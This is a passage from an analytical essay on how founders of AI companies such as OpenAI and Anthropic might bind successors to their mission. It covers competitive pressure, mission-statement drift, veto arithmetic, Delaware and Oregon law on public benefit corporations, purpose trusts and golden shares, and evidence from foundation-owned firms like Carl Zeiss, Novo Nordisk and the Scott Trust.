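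A company could tie its employees' shares to safety instead, so that they received more after three years without a serious accident. But whoever measured safety would have great influence over everyone's pay. Some harms might also take a decade to appear, and few recruits would wait that long for their money. The company could also pay staff in cash raised from bonds that it need not repay if it meets its social goals, but few investors want to buy such bonds.

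A stock-market listing could weaken this mechanism. It could allow some employees to sell shares they have earned, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. An engineer who has sold most of her shares has less to lose from a delay. Anthropic's founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The pledge reduces what they gain personally from a high share price, but it doesn't make them indifferent to the price, since a founder who expects her donations to save lives may mind a fall more than one who planned to spend the money on herself.

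### Pressure from competitors

Suppose a company plans to test a dangerous model for six months, and a rival will release a similar one in two. If the company waits, it spares the public perhaps two months of risk. It also loses customers, revenue and staff, and with them some of its influence over how the industry behaves. A director who cares only about the company's founding purpose could reasonably vote to release early. The rival's directors can make the same argument about this company, so both cut their testing short. The shorter period then becomes normal, and the directors start from it next time.

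The argument for early release depends on a prediction about the rival, and directors have an incentive to believe the prediction that suits them. They can avoid the problem by promising to slow down if others do. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but wants the rest of its proposals for pacing AI development to apply across the industry. Such a conditional promise is useful if the company works to bring the condition about, for example by supporting a law that would bind it too. If every company merely waits for the others, the promise doesn't require any of them to slow down.

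### Words that change their meaning

Founders write principles with the technology of their day in mind. When the technology changes, the wording can often be read in several ways, and current leaders decide which reading to adopt. They are likely to choose a plausible one that requires little of them. After a few years, people treat that reading as what the founders meant.

In its 2015 certificate of incorporation, OpenAI said it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". At the time, this mostly meant publishing the code of research software, which few people could have used to do much harm. Because "when applicable" leaves the decision to the board, the board could now publish nothing and still claim to comply. OpenAI also promised that licences to its AGI would benefit the nonprofit and the rest of humanity, and not investors. It defined AGI as AI that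 outperforms humans "at most economically valuable work". If a model can do most of the tasks in an office but cannot hold down any one job there, whoever interprets the definition decides whether the model counts as AGI, and a great deal of money depends on that decision.

Sometimes the wording of the principles changes. Willison (2026) collected the mission statements from OpenAI's tax returns for 2016 to 2024 and showed every edit. He notes that the American tax authority can use these statements to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed that the 2024 return no longer contained the word "safely". An earlier version referred to AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The new mission, as quoted in Fortune (2026), is "to ensure that artificial general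 intelligence benefits all of humanity".

Dropping "safely" is weaker evidence of drift than it looks, because the shorter wording closely follows the mission in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. The deleted words about financial return matter more. By 2024 OpenAI had been raising money from profit-seeking investors for years, so removing them mostly updated the statement to match a change that had already happened.

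### How long might a principle last?

These pressures can create a risk that looks negligible to directors in any one year but is large over a working lifetime. Suppose a company has the same probability *h* of abandoning a principle each year. The principle then survives *T* years with probability (1 − *h*)^*T*. If *h* is 2 per cent, the chance of survival is about 67 per cent after 20 years and 36 per cent after 50. If *h* is 5 per cent, those figures fall to about 36 and 8 per cent.

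These values of *h* are only illustrations. Scholars have studied the lifespans of many national constitutions, but AI companies are too few and too young for anyone to estimate a rate for them.

Founders can make a principle more likely to last by requiring a second body to approve any change to it. Suppose a board would agree to abandon the principle in 20 per cent of years. If the board can decide alone, the principle has about a 1 per cent chance of surviving for 20 years. If a trust must also agree, and would independently do so in 20 per cent of years, both will agree in only 4 per cent of years (0.2 × 0.2), and the chance of survival rises to about 44 per cent. The trust adds no protection if it always makes the same decision as the board.

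Most real cases fall in between. If *ρ* is the correlation between the two bodies' decisions, from 0 for independent bodies to 1 for bodies that always agree, the yearly risk is 0.04 + 0.16*ρ*.

| Who must agree to abandon the principle | Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| One body | 20% | 1% |
| Two bodies that always agree | 20% | 1% |
| Two bodies with a correlation of 0.5 | 12% | 8% |
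| Two independent bodies | 4% | 44% |
| Three independent bodies | 0.8% | 85% |

Even a moderate correlation between two bodies' decisions destroys most of the benefit of a second veto. Bodies with no members in common may still give way together, because the same event can lead both to do so. If the company nearly runs out of money in one year out of five, and both bodies would give way in exactly those years, the second veto adds no protection. Independence is even harder to achieve when the same people sit on both bodies, as most of OpenAI's directors do.

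Separate bodies choose Anthropic's board, but the founders have a say in both halves of it. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the company's trust elects three directors, and a shareholder vote that the founders control fills another three seats. The trust nominates the seventh director, who could break a tie, but it needs the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so its veto offers no protection when they choose to do so.

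The model's constant yearly risk is unrealistic. Suppose the risk is 1 per cent in each of nineteen quiet years and 50 per cent in one year of crisis. The principle would have an 83 per cent chance of surviving the quiet years, but only a 41 per cent chance of surviving all twenty. Crises are also when two otherwise independent bodies are most likely to agree.

The risk may also fall with age. In Haveman and Khaire's estimates, a ten-year-old magazine closed at about a third the rate of a one-year-old, other things being equal. Magazines may have grown sturdier as they aged, or the fragile ones may have closed first. Likewise, a company that has kept its principles for ten years may have been sturdy from the start, or it may not yet have met a serious crisis.

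The model also covers only decisions to abandon a principle, but most of the drift described here can happen without such a decision. Directors can shorten a testing period or reinterpret "when applicable" without amending anything, so a guardian whose only power is to refuse amendments could not stop them.

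## Which legal arrangements can bind successors, and who can undo them?

A guardian can block an amendment only if a certificate of incorporation, trust deed or contract gives her that power, and anyone who can rewrite that document can take the power away. Founders therefore need to know who can change each kind of document and by what vote. Delaware's rules matter most here because OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations.

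The directors and shareholders of an ordinary corporation can together change almost anything in its certificate, including the company's purpose, so the certificate is not a "forever" contract, as the online law textbook Open Casebook puts it. The directors have to propose any amendment, and the holders of a majority of the outstanding shares have to approve it. Founders can make amendments harder by requiring a larger majority in the certificate. Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, if a certificate requires a two-thirds vote for some action, only a two-thirds vote can remove that requirement.

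An ordinary amendment needs a majority of all outstanding shares, so shares that aren't voted count against it. If the holders of 70 per cent of the shares vote, an ordinary amendment needs about 71 per cent of the votes cast, and one that requires two-thirds of the outstanding shares needs about 95 per cent. In a listed company with many small shareholders, a two-thirds rule can make amendment almost impossible.

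### Charitable nonprofits

A charitable nonprofit has no shareholders, so it is controlled by its board, which often chooses its own successors. Charity law restricts the assets, which nobody may take out as an owner's profit, but the stated purpose is much less secure. A majority of all the directors of a Delaware nonprofit can amend its certificate, unless the certificate also requires members' consent. According to the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up*, a majority of the directors in office can also dissolve a nonprofit that has no voting members. Four directors on a board of seven can therefore take steps that would require shareholders' approval in a business. The main outside check is the state attorney general, who can go to court over a charity's purpose.

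Charitable trusts are usually harder to change than nonprofit corporations because the trustees have to ask a court. In Oregon, a court may modify or end a charitable trust only if the attorney general is a party to the case (Oregon Revised Statutes, 2021). The doctrine of cy-près allows courts to alter a charitable purpose that has become impossible or impracticable, while keeping close to the original. In Delaware, the founder's instructions take priority over the court's power (Delaware Code, 2023), so a founder can decide in advance where the property should go if her purpose fails.

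Delaware also prohibits nonprofits from merging with PBCs. A board that wants to turn a nonprofit laboratory into a business needs another route, such as selling the laboratory's assets at a price the attorney general can examine.

### Purpose trusts

Business owners often turn to purpose trusts when they retire. *The Oregon Stewardship Trust* (Gary, 2025) describes a group who founded a business with an environmental mission and want to preserve it, but may have to sell their shares to support themselves. A trust can hold the controlling shares after they leave, and its trustees must vote those shares for the stated purpose. However, the trust binds only the property it holds, so trustees with 10 per cent of the votes could be outvoted every time, even if they always followed that purpose.

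A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to complain if the trustees neglect its purpose. Delaware law, as reproduced by CounselStack, therefore provides for an "enforcer", named in the trust deed or appointed by the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court. Someone with a particular interest in the purpose may ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer, unless the deed rules this out. The deed can also give one person the exclusive right to sue. That protects the trust from meddling, but if the enforcer becomes too friendly with the trustees, nobody else can hold them to the purpose.

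If a trust has enforcers serving, Delaware normally requires each of them to consent, or state in writing that they do not object, before anyone modifies the trust without going to court. In 2019 Oregon created a version for businesses, called the stewardship trust, in which a committee directs the trustee. According to FlawFinder's copy of the statute, the committee members and enforcers can change or end the trust only if they all agree, unless the deed provides otherwise. No one can hold more than one of the three roles of trustee, committee member and enforcer. With five committee members and two enforcers, any one of the seven could therefore block a change or termination.

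### What Delaware requires of a PBC

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* makes it easy for directors to satisfy their duty to balance shareholders' returns against other people's interests and the stated public benefit. A decision satisfies the duty if the directors were informed and disinterested and the decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. Directors owe no duty to the people the stated public benefit is meant to help.

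At least every two years, the company must send its shareholders a report on its public benefit. The report must state the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, the facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. Because the directors choose both the objectives and the standards, they could define public benefit as the number of people using the product and report steady progress. The company need not publish the report or use an outside standard unless its certificate or bylaws require it.

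Delaware has made it easier for a company to stop being a PBC. It used to require approval from the holders of two-thirds of the outstanding shares. Almost all states with similar laws had such a supermajority requirement, according to Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020). In 2020 Delaware reduced the requirement to an ordinary majority (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Amendments to Delaware’s General Corporation Law*, 2020). The same reform made it easier to become a PBC, which had required approval from 90 per cent of each class of shares in 2013 and two-thirds of the voting shares from 2015, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The latest amendments to Delaware corporation law, which took effect in August 2026, did not change the PBC rules.

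After 2020, a company that had relied on the statute for its two-thirds rule kept that rule only if its own certificate contained it. Copying the statute's ordinary majority into a certificate may not protect it from later amendments. In 2023 Delaware lowered the vote that listed companies need for some changes to their number of shares. Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) explains that a certificate that merely recites the old majority does not preserve it. Founders who want protection have to expressly require a higher vote. Legislators could still change what such clauses can do, though amending the corporation law takes two-thirds of the members of each house (Delaware General Assembly, 2026).

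Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and the plaintiffs must together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares. In a listed company, the threshold is 2 per cent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Plaintiffs would need $20 billion worth of shares in a private company valued at $1 trillion, but only $2 million worth if the same company were listed. Listing therefore makes it far easier to sue, although plaintiffs must still show that the directors failed a lenient test.

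The PBC form is therefore better at permitting a mission than at compelling one. A director who wants to delay a dangerous model can cite the balancing duty if shareholders complain about lost revenue, but the duty seldom forces a board to delay a model it wants to release. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to draft their public benefit with "appropriate flexibility", which is sensible for a client but leaves a court with less to enforce. The duty still has some force against directors who never considered the public benefit at all, since their decision was hardly informed.

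### Special shares and the single veto

A certificate of incorporation can create classes of shares with different powers, such as extra votes or the right to elect certain directors, as Anthropic's does for its trust and its founders. It can also attach a veto to a single share, often called a golden share. For example, a company could give one share to an outside charity and require the charity's consent to change the company's purpose or sell its business. The share need not carry any right to profits.

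This veto is hard to remove. Under Delaware law, an amendment that adversely alters the special rights of a class of shares needs the approval of a majority of that class. If the class consists of one share, the directors and all the other shareholders together cannot remove the veto without the holder's consent. Issuing more ordinary shares does not dilute the veto either.

The veto covers only the actions that the certificate lists, so a clause about amendments may not cover a merger that has the same effect. Debt creates another gap. Delaware Courts describes a dispute involving a company called Stream, whose certificate required Class B shareholders to approve any sale of substantially all its assets or intellectual property. Stream argued that an agreement to transfer assets it had pledged to its lenders was invalid without that vote. Since August 2023, a new clause of this kind does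 not apply to certain transfers of pledged assets to lenders unless it expressly covers them. An AI company that borrowed against its models could lose them this way without its guardian ever agreeing to a sale.

### Foundations that own companies

In a foundation-owned company, the foundation's board controls the company through the foundation's shares, and the foundation has no owners. Its founding deed can require the board to keep control of the company. In Denmark, where this form is common, a public authority must also approve changes to the deed.

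American tax law has discouraged the arrangement since 1969 by limiting how much of a business a private foundation may own. The IRS's *Taxes on excess business holdings* gives the general limit as 20 per cent of the voting stock, including shares held by the foundation's "disqualified persons", such as its large donors and their families. The limit rises to 35 per cent if unconnected people have effective control of the company.

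Suppose a founder leaves her foundation 60 per cent of a company worth $10 billion, and nobody connected with the foundation owns any other shares. Under the U.S. Code's *Taxes on excess business holdings*, the foundation may keep a third of the gift and has five years to dispose of the rest, worth $4 billion. The Treasury can allow five more years for an unusually large and complex gift. If the foundation misses the deadline, it owes an initial tax of 10 per cent of the excess, or $400 million, for each tax year until the matter is resolved. The IRS's *Taxes on Excess Business Holdings* (1999) describes a further tax of 200 per cent, or $8 billion, if the foundation still refuses to sell, so no foundation could sensibly keep control.

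In 2018 Congress made an exception for foundations that own all of a company's voting stock and did not buy any of their stake. The company must pay the foundation all of its net operating income, less any reasonable reserve it sets aside. According to PolicyRisk, it must do so within 120 days. Large donors and their relatives may not work for the company or sit on its board. Most of the foundation's directors must be people who neither help run the company nor belong to a large donor's family.

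The exception allowed Newman's Own Foundation to keep the food company it inherited from the actor Paul Newman. The law firm Adler & Colvin doubts, in *Excess Business Holdings and 4943g*, that most family foundations could use it without reorganising, because donors' children often run both the foundation and the business. The exception is even less useful for AI companies, because the foundation would have to receive all the profits and investors expect a share. However, the limits apply to private foundations, so an American founder can still give control to a public charity, which draws its support more widely, or to a non-charitable purpose trust.

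### Contracts and licences

A company can also bind its future leaders by signing a contract with an outsider. For instance, it could give a research institute the right to test every model before release. The contract binds the company itself, so it still applies under a new chief executive. The company cannot cancel it by amending its certificate of incorporation, but the company and the institute can agree to end it at any time, even if the public would object. If the company breaks the contract, a court may award money rather than order it to allow the tests, and a rich company may prefer to pay.

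A licence can be firmer because it gives other people rights in the technology itself. Open-source copyleft licences, for example, require anyone who distributes a modified version to pass on the same freedoms. A licence to use a published model may still protect its users long after the company abandons the ideals that led it to publish.

### The six arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who holds power | What it binds | Who can normally change or end it |
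|---|---|---|---|
| Charitable nonprofit | Its board | Assets, which must serve charity | A majority of directors if no members vote; the attorney general can challenge them |
| Purpose trust | Trustees, with an enforcer who can sue them | Property in the trust, such as shares | In Delaware, a change made out of court needs every serving enforcer; in Oregon, the whole committee and all enforcers |
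| PBC | Directors, whom shareholders usually elect | Directors' decisions, loosely | The board and a majority of outstanding shares |
| Special share class | The holders of that class | Actions listed in the certificate | The board, a majority of outstanding shares and a majority of the class |
| Foundation-owned company | The foundation's board | The foundation's votes | Whoever may amend the deed; in Denmark, only with a public authority's approval |
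| Contract or licence | The company and the outside party | The company, whoever leads it | Both parties by agreement |

Founders can make most of these stricter, and they can combine them.

### A sale to a buyer with no mission

Suppose an AI company receives a $100 billion offer thirty years after its founding from a buyer who will run it purely for profit. None of the founders is still on the board, and the directors want to accept. Whether the buyer merges with the company or buys its assets, the directors must approve the deal, and then holders of a majority of the outstanding shares must vote for it.

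If the company is a PBC with no other protection, the sale will probably go through. The directors must consider the public benefit, but they can decide that the price outweighs it. They could also refuse the offer. Wilson Sonsini suggests that the PBC form may relieve the traditional pressure on boards to consider only short-term value in a sale. If holders of 40 per cent of the shares vote against the deal, they lose. They can sue, but they would have to show that the directors were conflicted, uninformed or plainly unreasonable. A two-thirds rule for mergers and asset sales would have let them block the deal.

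The holder of a veto share can block a sale of the company even if every other shareholder is in favour. The founders must list both mergers and asset sales in the certificate of incorporation as requiring the holder's consent, or the buyer will choose whichever one they left out. They also need to restrict transfers of the veto share, since the buyer might otherwise purchase it.

If a purpose trust holds most of the votes, its trustees can defeat the sale at the shareholders' vote. If the price tempts the trustees, the enforcer can take them to court. But the trustees might ask the court for permission to sell their shares. Under the Delaware Code's *Trusts*, the Court of Chancery can allow a sale unless the deed prohibits it. If the deed only requires somebody's consent, the court can override a refusal it finds unreasonable. The buyer then takes the shares free of the trust, which keeps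 the money but has no say over the AI. The rule refers to the interests of beneficiaries, which a purpose trust lacks, so founders can't be sure how a court would apply it, but an express ban on selling is safer than a consent clause.

A charitable nonprofit that controls the company can also vote against the sale. If the same people sit on both boards, though, they will have decided before the vote. Only the attorney general or a court could then stop the sale, and the attorney general might require only a fair price, since the proceeds would still go to charity.

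In a Danish-style company, the foundation's board must vote against the sale if the deed requires it to keep control. Changing the deed first would need the public authority's approval. The tax rule would probably have forced an American private foundation to sell most of its shares long before the offer.

The contract with the research institute might survive the sale, though it would not prevent it. In a merger, the combined company takes on the duty to allow testing. If the buyer purchases only the assets, it can usually leave the contract with the old company. If the old company then dissolves, Delaware law keeps it in existence for at least three years so that people can sue it, but it would no longer have any models for the institute to test.

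The strongest protection in this example is a veto share held by a purpose trust whose deed forbids selling the share, but the directors may not need to sell the company. They could license a copy of the model's weights to the buyer for a large fee while the company kept the original, its staff and its stated purpose. Delaware requires a shareholder vote on a sale of "all or substantially all" of a company's assets, but this licence would probably not count as one because the company would still have all its assets. The trust could stop the licence only if the founders had included licences of the model among the actions that need its consent.

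## How long have foundation-owned companies kept their founders' purpose?

Companies controlled by foundations offer the longest record of founders trying to bind their successors. The Carlsberg Foundation, which dates from 1876, still controls the Danish brewery. *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013) reports that foundations controlled a quarter of the 100 largest Danish companies, and that their companies made up 60 per cent of the main Danish stock market. Danish companies have to file accounts, so researchers can compare hundreds of foundation-owned companies with others. They have learned much more about how long these companies survive than about whether they keep their founders' purpose.

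### Survival past forty

*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned Danish companies with about 50,000 other limited companies, using data from 2003 to 2012. It excluded financial firms, very small companies and foundations for which business was a sideline. The foundation-owned companies were much larger, averaging 817 employees against 38, so the study also compared them separately with large firms and with family firms.

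An estimated 30 per cent of foundation-owned companies survive past 40, against 10 per cent of other companies. Companies that merged or went bankrupt were counted as not surviving. Among companies that had reached 30, about 70 per cent of the foundation-owned ones were still operating at 60, compared with only 20 per cent of the others. If the risk was constant over those thirty years, a foundation-owned company had about a 1.2 per cent chance of disappearing each year, compared with about 5.2 per cent for other companies.

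Advocates often quote a larger advantage. Corporate Rebels, a website about new ways of running companies, says steward-owned companies are "around six times more likely to still exist after 40 years", and Impact Terms' *Steward Ownership* gives the same multiple. The published figures are 30 and 10 per cent, a ratio of three to one. The multiple of six probably comes from an unfinished early draft of the research, which had 60 and 10 per cent.

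Even a multiple of three exaggerates how much foundations help companies survive, because founders usually hand over their shares late in life, when the company may be about 30 years old. A company that failed after five years never had the chance to become foundation-owned, so its failure counts against companies with other owners. Suppose every company, whoever owns it, has a 5.6 per cent chance of disappearing each year. About 10 per cent of all companies would reach the age of 40, but 56 per cent of those that reached 30 would do so. If foundations took over companies only at 30, a simple count would show foundation-owned companies reaching 40 more than five times as often, even though the foundations had made no difference.

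Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and partly address it by comparing companies from age 30, but some foundations take over later than that.

Family firms are probably the fairest comparison, because a founder who doesn't set up a foundation may well leave the company to her children. The table gives the study's estimates after allowing for differences such as size, profitability and industry.

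| Foundation-owned companies compared with | All other firms | Other large firms | Family firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation over time in the main owner's stake | 3.5 points lower | 2.7 points lower | 2.6 points lower |
| Odds of closing or merging | 36% lower | 58% lower | No clear difference |
| Equity as a share of assets | 11 points higher | 8 points higher | 6 points higher |
| Index of long-term investment, from 0 to 1 | 0.016 higher | 0.028 lower | No clear difference |

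Foundations therefore hold their stakes more steadily than families do, and their companies borrow less. But after allowing for those differences, the researchers could not show that foundation-owned companies were less likely than family firms to close or merge. Large foundation-owned companies also scored lower than other large firms on the index in the bottom row, which casts doubt on a claim by Corporate Rebels that steward-owned companies invest more in innovation. The index is crude, however, because it records whether a company reports any research spending but not how much.

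### Profits without profit-seeking owners

Hansmann and Thomsen (2021), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, find it striking that so many successful companies have long been under the complete control of foundation boards. Standard economic theory predicts that such companies will perform badly, because the board usually appoints its own members, they receive fixed pay, and no bidder can take the company over against their wishes.

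The prediction has mostly failed. Thomsen (1996), in *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*, found that among the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992, the foundation-owned ones did slightly better than the rest. Schröder and Thomsen (2025), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, studied 296 listed companies around the world from 2001 to 2020, 97 of them foundation-owned. They matched each foundation-owned company with others of similar size in the same industry. After further adjustments, the foundation-owned companies' yearly return on assets was 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher. Investors also valued them more highly relative to their assets.

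Foundation-owned companies seem to carry less risk as well. Their growth and profits vary less, and Schröder and Thomsen found that their valuations held up better after the 2008 financial crisis. This caution may slow their growth. *Steward Ownership Lessons from Enterprise Foundations* (2025), a set of slides summarising the research, lists similar profitability "but perhaps slower growth".

Foundations are also not especially forgiving of poor results. In the Danish data, foundation-owned companies normally had lower manager turnover than similar firms, but the difference disappeared after a year of losses.

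Schröder and Thomsen say they have shown only that foundation ownership can compete, not that it is inherently better. Founders with promising companies are more likely to set up a foundation, so the companies might have prospered anyway. Schröder and Thomsen reply that the foundations in their sample had held their stakes for 44 years on average, and that no founder can see that far ahead. This partly answers the objection, but the average covers only foundations that still own a company.

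Much of this research comes from a single group at Copenhagen Business School, and foundations have paid for part of it. The 2018 article originally omitted this funding. *Corrigendum* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) disclosed grants from nine foundations, including Novo Nordisk's. The group has also published results unfavorable to its funders, such as the low investment scores of large companies, but a replication by researchers with other funding would be valuable.

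### Distance between the two boards

Hansmann and Thomsen studied 113 Danish foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2008 to learn why some foundations oversee their companies better than others. They combined several features of each foundation's structure into one measure, called "managerial distance", of how separate the foundation's identity is from the company's. A foundation has very little distance if its directors also run the company, and more if they meet separately and judge the company by its results.

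Companies performed better financially when the distance was greater. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that distance turns the foundation's directors into "virtual owners", who receive information and face decisions in roughly the form that an outside investor would. A director who sees only a failing product's sales figures has less reason to make excuses for it than one who helped design it. Hansmann and Thomsen expected this to hold only within limits, since a board can be too remote to understand what it owns.

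The association was statistically robust, but it doesn't show that distance causes success. Foundations might leave a thriving company alone and put their own people in charge of a struggling one. Poor results would then reduce the distance and produce the same pattern. A particularly competent founder might also have built a better company and designed a better foundation.

The study also measured only financial performance. A board judging whether a new AI model is dangerous might do better with less distance, because it would need people close to the engineers.

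### When a company outlives its purpose

Danish foundations also operate under unusual rules. Until 1987, founders could give their shares to a foundation without paying inheritance tax or tax on the accrued gains, so some may have been motivated more by saving tax than by principle. The tax break helps to explain why Denmark has so many foundations, but it can't explain the companies' later profits, because they paid the same tax on those as other companies did.

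Danish foundations must publish annual reports, and public officials check that they obey the law and their own charters. When Hansmann and Thomsen wrote, officials could not interfere in business decisions. They could replace a foundation's board for gross violations, but the two researchers knew of only one recent case. Supervision may still deter violations. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of studies from several countries, concludes that the model needs a climate of good governance "that cannot be taken for granted".

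Like the study of American magazines, the research on survival measures whether a business lasts, not whether it keeps its principles. It would count a company as a failure if its directors closed it because they could no longer run it as the founder wished.

The distinction between keeping a company alive and keeping its founder's purpose matters less in Denmark than it would elsewhere. According to an article published by the Carlsberg Foundation, a foundation's purpose often includes the company's long-term development as well as charitable grants. If a founder wanted above all to keep his brewery going, its survival is good evidence that his successors did what he asked. An AI company that exists to benefit humanity is different because its purpose could require it to withhold its best product or even shut down.

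Schröder and Thomsen come closest to measuring purpose directly. They found that foundation-owned companies were more likely than others to publish a purpose beyond profit, especially if the foundation was charitable. But a company can publish a purpose that its directors don't act on. The histories of individual foundations are more informative, particularly where someone had to decide what the founder's purpose required.

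### Carl Zeiss: one statute and two claimants

The physicist Ernst Abbe set up the Carl Zeiss Foundation in the German town of Jena in 1889, a year after his business partner, Carl Zeiss, died. He gave it his shares in their optical works and in the Schott glassworks. The statute he wrote in 1896 gave employees paid holidays, pensions and a share of the profits, forbade discrimination by descent, religion or politics, and limited the highest salaries to ten times what an average worker earned. Abbe also had a department of the state government administer the foundation.

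Abbe's choice of the state as guardian caused trouble when control of the state changed. American troops occupied Jena in 1945 and took dozens of Zeiss managers and scientists west before the Soviet army arrived. The group started again in Oberkochen, in what became West Germany. The Soviet zone's authorities expropriated the Jena works in 1948, and the western authorities moved the foundation's legal seat to Heidenheim the next year. Each side now had a Zeiss company and a body that claimed to be Abbe's foundation.

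The two sides fought over the name in courts around the world. In 1966 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that an East German district council could authorise a lawsuit in the foundation's name. The companies settled most of the dispute in 1971 by dividing the countries in which each could use the name. They and their foundations reunited after Germany did.

Abbe's statute could not prevent this, because both claimants accepted it and disagreed only about who had the right to carry it out. The western company had lost the factory, but it had the people who knew how to make the lenses. An AI company that stored its models in several countries could face a similar dispute if two governments each appointed a board for it, though both boards might have complete copies of the models.

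Until 2004, Zeiss and Schott were legally parts of the foundation. A reform that year made each a separate company with the foundation as its only shareholder. This took the foundation out of day-to-day management and gave it more of the distance that Hansmann and Thomsen recommend. The foundation still funds science and still owns all of both companies. Abbe's purpose has lasted for well over a century, although some of his rules no longer set the companies apart. By the time of the reform, German law and union agreements guaranteed most workers much of what he had promised his own.

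### Novo Nordisk: a foundation takes charge

The Novo Nordisk Foundation took its present form in 1989, when two rival Danish insulin makers and their foundations merged. Its purposes are to provide a stable basis for its companies and to support scientific and humanitarian work. It owns about 28 per cent of the shares in Novo Nordisk, the drug company, but has about 77 per cent of the votes because most of its shares carry ten times as many votes as the publicly traded shares.

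The foundation used those votes in 2025. Novo Nordisk had become Europe's most valuable company because of its obesity drugs, then lost ground to an American rival, and its share price fell by more than half. In May the company announced that its chief executive would leave. In October its chairman, Helge Lund, and the six other independent directors said they would leave too, because the foundation wanted to replace most of the board at once and they had proposed a gradual renewal. In November shareholders elected Lars Rebien Sørensen as chairman. He already chaired the foundation and had previously run the company for sixteen years.

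This was arguably good stewardship. The foundation had a duty to keep the company strong, judged that the directors had reacted too slowly, and acted. Scattered small shareholders might have waited much longer. But the foundation was also responsible for that board, since nobody could have been elected without its votes. Sørensen now leads both the company and the body that supervises it, so if he makes mistakes, the people best placed to remove him are his colleagues at the foundation. Investors with nearly three-quarters of the capital cannot outvote the foundation.

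The episode also shows why it is hard to infer cause and effect from the study of managerial distance. Novo Nordisk's results worsened before the distance shrank. If the company does badly over the next few years, a statistician who looked only at its structure and results might blame the overlap between the boards for a decline that began before the overlap did.

The crisis concerned sales and the share price, which anyone can look up. It is little evidence of whether the foundation would act as decisively if the company were selling plenty of drugs but had stopped, say, researching a disease that affects only poor countries.

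### The Scott Trust: selling a newspaper to protect another

John Scott owned *The Manchester Guardian*, a British newspaper now called *The Guardian*. His father and brother had died in 1932, and he feared that inheritance tax after his own death would force a sale. In 1936 he gave the paper to a trust to protect its financial and editorial independence. By tradition, the trust tells each new editor only to carry on "as heretofore". That instruction would not work as a legal rule, but it has suited a newspaper fairly well because an editor can adapt to the times and still recognise what kind of paper she has inherited.

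In 2008 the trustees replaced the trust with a company, the Scott Trust Limited, because English private trusts normally have to end at some point and a company can go on indefinitely. They wrote the old purpose into the company's constitution, and its shares pay no dividends. But the change may have made the purpose easier to alter. Holders of 75 per cent of the votes can amend an English company's articles unless those articles set a stricter rule, and in this company the directors hold the votes. The purpose's protection therefore depends a good deal on how firmly the articles entrench it.

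The trust's managers have been willing to sell almost everything else. In 2010 they sold the *Manchester Evening News*, whose profits had supported *The Guardian* for decades. Four years later they sold their remaining stake in the car-sales business Auto Trader for about £600 million and put the proceeds into a fund that now covers *The Guardian*'s losses.

*The Observer*, a Sunday paper founded in 1791, was a harder case. The group had owned it since 1993, and many of its journalists thought the trust protected them too. In December 2024 the trust agreed to sell it to Tortoise Media, a small news start-up, and staff at both papers went on strike. The sale went through in April 2025. The trust put £5 million into Tortoise and took a 9 per cent stake.

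The strikers and the trust disagreed partly about the trust's purpose. If it existed to protect liberal journalism, selling a liberal newspaper to a company with less money behind it looks like a breach. If it existed to protect *The Guardian*, the sale was permissible, and might even have been required if *The Observer* was depleting the fund. The constitution supports the trust's position because it names *The Guardian* and does not contain the broader promise the journalists had relied on.

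In this case, the purpose survived because the trust gave up businesses that the founder's successors could have kept. A study that counted only the companies would record several exits.

### What AI companies share with them, and what they lack

Like these companies, OpenAI and Anthropic have all or most of their directors chosen by bodies that have no owners. They also depend on long-term research and sell products whose quality customers can't easily check. Schröder and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies did especially well in the life sciences, where buyers also have trouble judging quality. A hospital may trust a drug maker more if nobody gets rich when it cuts corners, and a bank could reason the same way when choosing an AI model.

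But Abbe gave his foundation a business that already made money, as founders of Danish foundations generally did. The AI companies adopted their structures early, while they were still looking for a way to pay for their research. Almost all the evidence on survival comes from companies that had passed that stage, so it offers little guidance about companies that haven't.

The need for outside capital is an even bigger difference. Thomsen and colleagues warn that foundation ownership suits only companies with enough equity and cash to finance much of their growth internally. Anthropic, by contrast, has committed to buying far more computing power than its cash on hand would cover.

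A foundation can keep control of a company that sells shares to outside investors. Suppose the foundation starts with all the shares, and the company sells new ones in five rounds, each time leaving the new investors with 20 per cent of the enlarged company. The foundation ends up with 33 per cent of the shares (0.8<sup>5</sup>), but if each of its shares has ten votes and everyone else's has one, it still has 83 per cent of the votes. Novo Nordisk has a similar structure. Zeiss instead sells shares in a subsidiary, the medical-equipment maker Carl Zeiss Meditec, which doesn't change the foundation's ownership of the parent company.

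These arrangements protect the foundation's votes, but the company still faces pressure to please the investors it needs for its next funding round. Novo Nordisk's foundation could replace a board without asking investors for anything because the company funded itself.

A stock-market listing may add to the pressure. Schröder and Thomsen found that listed foundation-owned companies earned about 3.4 percentage points less on their assets than comparable unlisted ones, and invested less. They suggest that outside shareholders push the listed companies towards short-term earnings. The gap may also exist because different kinds of company choose to list, which matching on size and industry would not rule out.

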